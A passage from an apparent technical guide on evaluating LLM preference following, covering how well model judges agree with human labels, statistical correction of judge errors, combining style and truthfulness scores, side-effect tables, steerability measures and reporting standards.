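| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 1.0 |

Both students recognised 34 of the 36 responses that made too little use of the history, while the best judge with published individual results recognised 23. Claude Opus 4.6 also took part and may have done better, but the public version of the paper leaves out its individual results.

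The last column matters as much as the others. In the full benchmark, a judge that always answered "too much" would recognise 67.7% of the errors, slightly more than Kimi K2.5 did, but it would reject every good response. The average of the share of errors recognised and the share of good responses accepted is 85% for people, 75% for GLM-5 and 71% for Kimi K2.5.

People were much worse at recognising responses that overused the history, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both did better. One such response recommends a restaurant and compares the choice to the user's rule about avoiding tribute bands, which many readers might find odd but harmless. When people accept a response that the benchmark counts as an error, either they have missed something or the benchmark is too strict. If the aim is to predict what users will mind, a judge that flags more of these responses isn't necessarily better.

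When the judges compared the good response directly with the faulty one, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the good one got a higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9%, and a lower score in about 1%. Counting ties as half right would raise the 63.0% to 81%, so much of the gap between the two methods comes from a five-point scale being too coarse to separate similar responses.

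### Why the results conflict

The five studies asked their judges to do quite different things:

| Study | Responses | Source of the human verdict | What the judge knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | One meets the rubric, one avoids it | Annotators with the rubric | The rubric | 97.5% agreement |
| Feng and colleagues | Single answers | Annotators with the judge's guidelines | The preference and how far it applies | Weighted kappa of 0.87 |
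| Dong and colleagues | Two answers | The person described | A persona | 59 to 95% agreement (GPT-4) |
| *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* | One generic, one personalised | Third parties | Relevant facts about the user | Correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 |
| *PersEvalBench* | Single responses | The benchmark's design, and two third parties | The whole history | 29 to 68% of errors recognised, against 76% for people |

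The judge agrees with people most often when the two responses are very different. In each of Ma and colleagues' pairs, the two answers differ on nearly everything the user asked for. But a generic answer and a personalised one from the same model may differ in only a few sentences, and people often have no clear favourite.

Agreement also rises when human raters use the same instructions as the judge. Comparing the judge with annotators who share its rubric tests whether it can apply that rubric. Users who choose freely may care about things that no rubric mentions, in which case even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will sometimes mispredict their choices.

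Judges tend to agree with people more often when they know more about the preference. The evidence for this factor is the clearest because some of it comes from a single judge. In the study by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement ranged from 59% to 95%, depending largely on how much the persona revealed. The judges that Pitis and colleagues tested were also less accurate when they had to infer the criterion from the user's situation.

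The judges in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* had the relevant facts about the user, but a fact such as "the user is a Java developer" doesn't determine how an answer should change. A stated preference such as "the user wants concise answers" comes much closer to determining it. Judges of stated style preferences should therefore agree with people better than these judges did. They probably won't reach 97.5% agreement, because real systems rarely produce pairs in which one answer does the exact opposite of what the user asked.

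### Checks by other models and by the users themselves

Some benchmarks use other models instead of people to check the judge. Tsaknakis and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in their test of hidden preferences, then had three Claude models read each conversation with its verdicts and vote on whether GPT-4o had followed its instructions. By their votes, GPT-4o followed its instructions in 74% of conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for Mistral 7B.

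Tsaknakis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was the right choice, and it clearly beat the two alternatives, but the check still found a problem in about one conversation in four. The error rate for a single verdict may be much lower, because each conversation can contain up to ten verdicts. If a typical conversation had five verdicts and a single mistake counted as a problem, having 74% of conversations without a problem would correspond to about 94% of verdicts being right. A wrong pass does more damage than a wrong fail, because it ends the conversation and counts as a success.

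Models can share the same mistakes. In the second stage of *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, five models and three people decided which facts about a user were relevant. The average kappa was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two people and only 0.30 between a model and a person. Checking one of those models against the other four would have made it look reliable, although all five selected at least twice as many facts as people did.

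At the other extreme, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, let users judge answers written for them. Their method, like that of Lee and colleagues, gives each user different weights on a shared set of reward functions. In the study, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The method learned a volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, and the last 15 tested the result, but the volunteers didn't know about this split. In each test pair, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer's taste. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

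That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 test choices were independent. If the researchers treated each volunteer as one observation, the width implies that the method worked much better for some people than for others, and that individual win rates were typically about 20 points above or below the average. A judge that simulates one typical user would miss this variation.

The volunteers judged the answers by their own preferences, but the study doesn't establish whether personalisation explains all of the gain, because adapting an answer might improve it for everybody. The researchers could have tested this by also showing each volunteer answers adapted to another volunteer's taste. If people liked those just as much, the gain would have come from a generally better style rather than from personalisation.

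Simulated users also gave the method a higher score. When a model judged on behalf of users in the PRISM dataset, answers personalised after ten choices won 80.2% of comparisons with non-personalised ones. The two tests used different underlying models and reward functions, so the judge may explain only part of the 13-point difference.

### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

A judge doesn't have to be perfect if the evaluator knows how often it is wrong. The evaluator can estimate this from a few hundred human labels and adjust the score:

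1. Sample the responses to label. Include many hard cases, such as those where two judges disagree, the verdict changes with the order of the answers or the response names the preference. Add a random sample of the rest, and record each response's chance of selection.
2. Ask the users themselves to label the responses. If that isn't possible, use at least two third parties. They should see everything the judge sees except its verdict.
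3. Calculate what share of the responses that follow the preference the judge recognises, and what share of those that don't. Give each label a weight of one divided by its chance of selection.
4. Correct the judge's score with these two rates.

Having the relevant context matters for judges as well as people. In a test on 50 histories from *PersEvalBench*, judges wrongly flagged 12% of good responses, and this rose to 68% when the messages that established the relevant preference were deleted.

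For the last step, let $t$ be the true share of responses that follow the preference, $a$ the share of those that the judge recognises, and $b$ the share of the other responses that it recognises as not following. The judge passes a fraction $a$ of the first group and, by mistake, a fraction $1-b$ of the second, so the observed pass rate is

$$q = a\,t + (1-b)(1-t), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = \frac{q - (1-b)}{a - (1-b)}.$$

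Suppose the judge recognises 95% of responses that follow the preference and 70% of those that don't, as in the first table of this section. It then passes 30% of the responses that it should fail. These are the corrected scores for two systems:

| System | Judge's score | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | (0.80 - 0.30)/0.65 | 76.9% |
| B | 74% | (0.74 - 0.30)/0.65 | 67.7% |

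After the correction, both scores fall and the gap between the systems grows from 6 points to 9.2, because the judge had counted some of B's failures as successes. The correction multiplies random error by the same factor as the gap, so the evidence that A is better is no stronger than before.

The corrected scores are also less precise than they look. If the judge scored 500 responses from system A and each of the two recognition rates came from 100 labelled responses, the 95% margin of error around 76.9% would be about 8 points.

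The correction amplifies random error more when the judge is weaker. On the 100 histories that the students labelled, Kimi K2.5 accepted 74% of the good responses and correctly diagnosed 68% of the errors. With those rates, the denominator in the formula would be 0.42 (0.74 + 0.68 − 1), and the correction would multiply random error in the score by 2.4. Kimi K2.5 would do somewhat better at a plain yes/no verdict, because the 68% excludes errors that it flagged with the wrong diagnosis. If a judge accepted good and bad responses at the same rate, the denominator would be zero and no correction would be possible.

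The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both systems. If system B often opens with "Since you like concise answers", the judge might recognise only 60% of its failures, and B's corrected score would be 61.8% instead of 67.7%. The evaluator therefore needs human labels for every system, and reusing recognition rates from another benchmark is especially risky.

Doubly robust estimation is another way to combine the two kinds of verdict. It starts from the judge's verdicts on all $N$ responses and adds a correction from the labelled ones:

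$$\hat t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\, j_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(h_i - j_i)\right].$$

Here $j_i$ is the judge's verdict on response $i$ and $h_i$ is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the response and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the evaluator selected it for labelling.

Suppose the judge passes 400 of 500 responses, and the evaluator labels all 100 hard cases and a random 100 of the 400 easy ones. Among the hard cases, the judge passed 25 responses that people failed and failed 5 that people passed, so its count is 20 too high. Among the labelled easy cases, it passed 3 that people failed and failed 2 that people passed, so its count is 1 too high. Each labelled easy case represents four responses, so the excess across all easy cases is about 4. The corrected score is (400 - 20 - 4)/500, or 75.2%. Treating all 200 labels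 as a random sample would have given 69.5%, which overcorrects because hard cases make up half of the labels but only a fifth of the responses.

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the selection probabilities or the predictions used in place of $j_i$ are accurate. When the selection probabilities are correct, a worse judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. An evaluator who draws the sample knows these probabilities, so this condition is easy to meet.

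Neither correction can remove errors in the human labels. These errors can make even a perfect judge seem wrong and lead the evaluator to "correct" scores that were already right. It is therefore worth having the actual users label at least a small part of the sample, so that the evaluator can measure the third parties' errors as well as the judge's.

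## Combining the scores and comparing systems

A test of preference following gives several scores for each system, and the system that follows preferences best may not be the most truthful. Suppose style is the share of responses that do what the user asked, truth is the share of factual questions answered correctly, and the evaluator has already corrected both for the judge's errors:

| System | Style | Truth | Average |
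|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

B is better than C on both measures, so nobody has a reason to choose C, while the choice between A and B depends on what matters to the user. You can't see this from the averages, which make the three systems look similar and clearly ordered. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so B dominates C. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of A and B.

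*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses a stricter definition of dominance, in which one system must be better than the other on every measure. If C's truth score were also 0.88, C would stay on the front under this definition, because a user who cares only about truth would have no reason to reject it. The paper used votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to compare models on code, mathematics and following instructions, and found three models on the front.

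### Weights and minimum scores

To pick one system from the front, an evaluator can give each measure a weight. If style has weight $w$ and truth has weight $1 - w$, A scores $0.80 + 0.10w$ and B scores $0.88 - 0.08w$. A scores higher only if $w$ is more than 0.08/0.18, or about 44%.

That figure depends on the scale. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) first rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1, using its minimum and maximum. If the minimum and maximum come from the three systems in the table, A gets 1 for style and 0 for truth, while B gets 0.17 for style and 1 for truth. Style then needs more than 55% of the weight for A to win, so equal weights favour B instead of A. Removing C lowers the threshold to 50%, even though nobody would choose C. Fixing each measure's minimum and maximum in advance prevents the threshold from changing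 when systems are added or removed.

A weighted average lets a very good score make up for a very bad one. The harmonic mean limits this. A system that scores 1.0 for style and 0.2 for truth has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.33. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses the harmonic mean to combine three ratings of a response.

A simpler option is to set a minimum for truth and pick the system with the best style score among those that meet it:

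| Minimum truth | Systems that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A, B, C | A |
| 0.85 | B, C | B |
| 0.90 | None | None |

This rule can pick a system that no set of weights would. Suppose a fourth system, D, scores 0.84 for style and 0.83 for truth. D is on the Pareto front, but A or B beats it at every weight. With a minimum truth score of 0.82, D is the best choice, because A fails and D has a higher style score than B. The evaluator should also allow for error near the minimum. With 500 factual questions, A's 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so its true score may be below a minimum of 0.80.

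Evaluators could estimate the weights from users' choices, but this risks giving truthfulness too little weight. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of users' tastes to about 115,000 Arena votes, with a judge rating each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. They estimate that a typical user prefers a response rated 10 to an otherwise identical one rated 7 only 57% of the time, but prefers a response that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. They also estimate that about 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

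Some of these users may not have noticed the errors, and the judge may have been wrong about some of the errors. A second judge agreed with the first on 81% of responses when the ratings were grouped as low, middle or high, but it moved more than half of the middle group to low or high. Users did care about serious errors, since 73% of the time they preferred a response rated 7 to one rated 3. Still, weights based on votes could favour a longer answer over a more accurate one, which is a good reason to require a minimum score for truthfulness.

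### A table of side effects

PERG measures what a style request does to accuracy, but a request can also change traits that the user didn't mention. A table with the requested trait in rows and every measured trait in columns makes this visible. These invented figures are changes from the non-personalised baseline:

| Request | Creativity (1 to 10) | Uplifting tone (1 to 10) | Length | Correct answers |
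|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | +2.4 | +0.9 | +45% | -3 points |
| Uplifting | +0.5 | +2.1 | +15% | -1 point |
| Verbose | +0.2 | +0.1 | +110% | -2 points |
| Concise | -0.6 | -0.4 | -60% | -1 point |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.0 | +0.1 | +2% | -1 point |

The request for creativity worked, but it also made answers 45% longer, which would annoy a user who wanted one fresh image in a short answer. The extra length may also have raised the creativity score, so that row is worth repeating with a fixed length. The last row, which shows how much any added text changes the answers, suggests that only about 2 of the 3 points of accuracy lost in the first row come from the request for creativity.

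*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes tables of this kind for eight models and 13 traits, such as friendly, professional and informative. Each cell is the share of comparisons in which a judge found that the response written with the style request showed the column's trait more strongly than a neutral response, so 50% means no effect. On average, scores for unrequested traits were 16.6 points away from 50%.

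Some of that is unsurprising, because a friendlier response should also seem more caring. A less welcome effect is that when Llama-3.1-8B was friendly in everyday conversation, its responses seemed more professional than neutral ones only 37.6% of the time. The effects can also be asymmetric. In everyday conversation, requests to be helpful made responses more outgoing, but requests to be outgoing made them less helpful.

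Correcting a side effect usually weakened the requested trait. Asking for both traits, as in "friendly but professional", improved the neglected trait by 28.5 points on average but lowered the requested one by 13.5. Training models to show both traits lowered the requested one by more, between 22 and 27 points.

Cho and colleagues asked for the same length in the styled and neutral responses, and left out traits such as concise and detailed. This keeps length from influencing the judge, but their tables can't show whether a style request makes answers longer. An evaluator who cares about length needs results with and without the length request.

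*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) summarizes side effects as one number, the average size of the changes in traits that nobody asked to change. This number is convenient for comparing many methods, but it can't replace the table, because it is the same whether four traits each change by 5 points or one changes by 20 and the other three stay the same.

### Measuring steerability

A table of averages doesn't show whether each response changed by the right amount. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure this for requests to rewrite a text. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is a move from one point to another.

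Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the goal and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The error $z^* - \hat z$ has a part along the requested direction, $e_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_\perp$. The three measures are

$$\text{Steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{Orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}.$$

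Miscalibration is the error in the requested change divided by the requested change, and orthogonality is the unrequested change divided by the total change. Lower is better for all three.

Suppose a user wants to raise a text's length from 0.2 to 0.6 and keep its formality at 0.4. The model raises the length to 0.5 and the formality to 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2}$, or 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the text fell a quarter short of the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, because most of the movement was in formality.

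Chang and colleagues tested 64 texts with 32 goals each, spread evenly so that unusual requests, such as making a text more formal but shorter, counted as much as common ones. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing the text's properties at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.72, so a typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones.

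The model also tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Requests that went against this tendency, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, had a median error of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for requests that matched it. Better prompts did little to reduce side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. The best of four rewrites by the small Llama-3.1-8B had a lower error (0.40) than a single rewrite by GPT-4.1 (0.43).

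Training helped less than the steering error suggests. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's average error from 0.30 to 0.12, but average orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.15 to 0.16. The untrained model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects but doesn't make the requested changes. Orthogonality is therefore only useful alongside miscalibration.

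These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The measures can include creativity if the evaluator has a judge whose scores are reliable enough. Chang and colleagues used only formulas so that a judge's errors wouldn't be mistaken for the model's.

### Rankings for individual users

If users give style different weights, A is better for those who give it more than 44% of the total weight, and B is better for everyone else. An evaluator can therefore report the share of users each system suits best, as well as the average score.

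The most direct way to check whether an overall ranking reflects individual users' preferences is to rank the systems separately for each user, as Gârbacea and colleagues did for 115 people on Chatbot Arena. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 by Elo and 0.04 by Bradley-Terry, but individual correlations varied widely. They ranged from -0.32 to 0.90 by Elo, with 80 of the 115 users below 0.5, and from -0.55 to 0.75 by Bradley-Terry, where fewer than 10% of users had a statistically significant correlation.

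An evaluator can estimate how much of the difference between a user's ranking and the overall ranking is noise from small numbers of votes by splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves. If those rankings had a correlation of 0.14, a ranking from all the user's votes would have a reliability of about 0.25. A user who fully shared the overall taste would then show a correlation of only about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with the overall ranking, so an observed correlation of 0.43 would mean close agreement.

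Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their questions. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with predicting the average ratings for every user. The improvement would be good evidence of real differences in taste, since noise isn't predictable, but it is probably overstated. The test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the design of their prediction models by how well they did on those same 18.

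Most users cast too few votes to produce a reliable ranking for each person. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), one Arena dataset has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Fradkin and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating how much tastes vary across all voters and then simulating users with those tastes. For 53% of the simulated users, the best of ten models was different from the best model for the average user.

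A simulated system got a response from each of the ten models and picked the one that suited the user. Its pick beat the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average, 65% of the time. Picking from ten Gemini responses won 61% of the time, so much of the gain comes from having several responses to choose from. Telling Gemini what the user likes won 68% of the time. Links accounted for about two-fifths of the gain from telling Gemini the user's preferences, and the scoring counts links even if they don't work.

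These results also depend on the assumption that tastes are stable. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so a user who wants detail on Monday and brevity on Tuesday is counted as two users with opposite tastes.

### How certain is a difference?

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose A follows the preference on 400 of 500 questions and B on 380, a difference of 4 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% margin of error is 5.1 points, so the difference could be chance. But suppose both succeed on 360 questions, only A on 40 and only B on 20. The standard error of the paired difference is

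$$\sqrt{\frac{(40+20)/500 - 0.04^2}{500}} = 0.015,$$

which gives a margin of 3.0 points. A is probably better after all.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further, because the same model can write a good answer once and a poor one the next time. In a programming test with 164 questions, discussed by Wang (2025) in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

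When the same question appears under four traits, its four scores may be correlated. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 3\rho}$ times what it would be for independent scores. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 scores give the same standard error as 800 independent ones. In Miller's examples from published tests with related questions, the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

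The correlation can also be negative. If A always writes more than B, it may win on "verbose" and lose on "concise" for the same question, and the naive calculation then overstates the error. The evaluator can handle both cases by averaging the difference between the systems over the four traits for each question, then calculating the standard error from the 500 averages. For more complicated scores, the evaluator can repeatedly draw whole questions at random, with all their traits, and recalculate the result each time. Any correction for the judge's errors should be recalculated each time too, using redrawn human labels.

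A large side-effect table also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Cho and colleagues' tables each have 156 cells for traits that nobody requested, so about eight would look significant at the 5% level even if no request had any side effect. They corrected for this with Holm's method, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also offers. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/156, the next below 0.05/155, and so on until one fails.

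More questions don't reduce the error that comes from relying on one judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this with three judges and five versions of the prompt on Arena comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the interval contained that average more often because it was wider. When the judges rated responses on a scale, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

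Comparing two systems cancels part of a judge's error, because a lenient judge raises both scores, but it doesn't remove a bias toward one system's style. If A's lead over B is 6, 4 and -1 points under three judges, the average lead is 3 points, but the third judge scored B higher. Three judges are too few to estimate the variation between judges well, so publishing all three figures is more informative than publishing only the average.

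### What a report must state

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide a form with 45 questions for documenting an evaluation that uses a judge. For a test of preference following, others need at least the following to repeat the work:

- **Questions:** the full set, its source, the rules for removing questions, and the number of distinct questions as well as the number of scores.
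- **Preferences:** the exact wording of each request, where the model sees it, and how the judge's instructions define the trait.
- **Systems:** exact versions, sampling settings, length limits, the number of answers per question, and the share of answers cut off by a limit.
- **Baseline:** the prompt for the non-personalised baseline and its score on every trait, since win rates against it can be too close to 100% to separate systems.
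- **Judge:** the exact version, date of use, settings and full prompt, the order of the answers, and the treatment of ties. *JudgeArena* (2026), a tool for running such tests, saves these details in a file that researchers can share.
- **Rejected set-ups:** the other judges and prompts that the evaluator tried, with their results, because trying enough of them could make almost any method look good.
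- **Human check:** who labelled the responses, what they knew about the user, and how often the judge was right for each system.
- **Scores:** every trait and truth separately, the full side-effect table, and any weights or minimum scores, with a note of whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results.
- **Uncertainty:** paired differences with their margins of error, the unit of resampling (such as whole questions or users), the number of comparisons, and the results for each judge.
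- **Raw data:** all responses and verdicts, so that others can apply a different judge or different weights without running the systems again.
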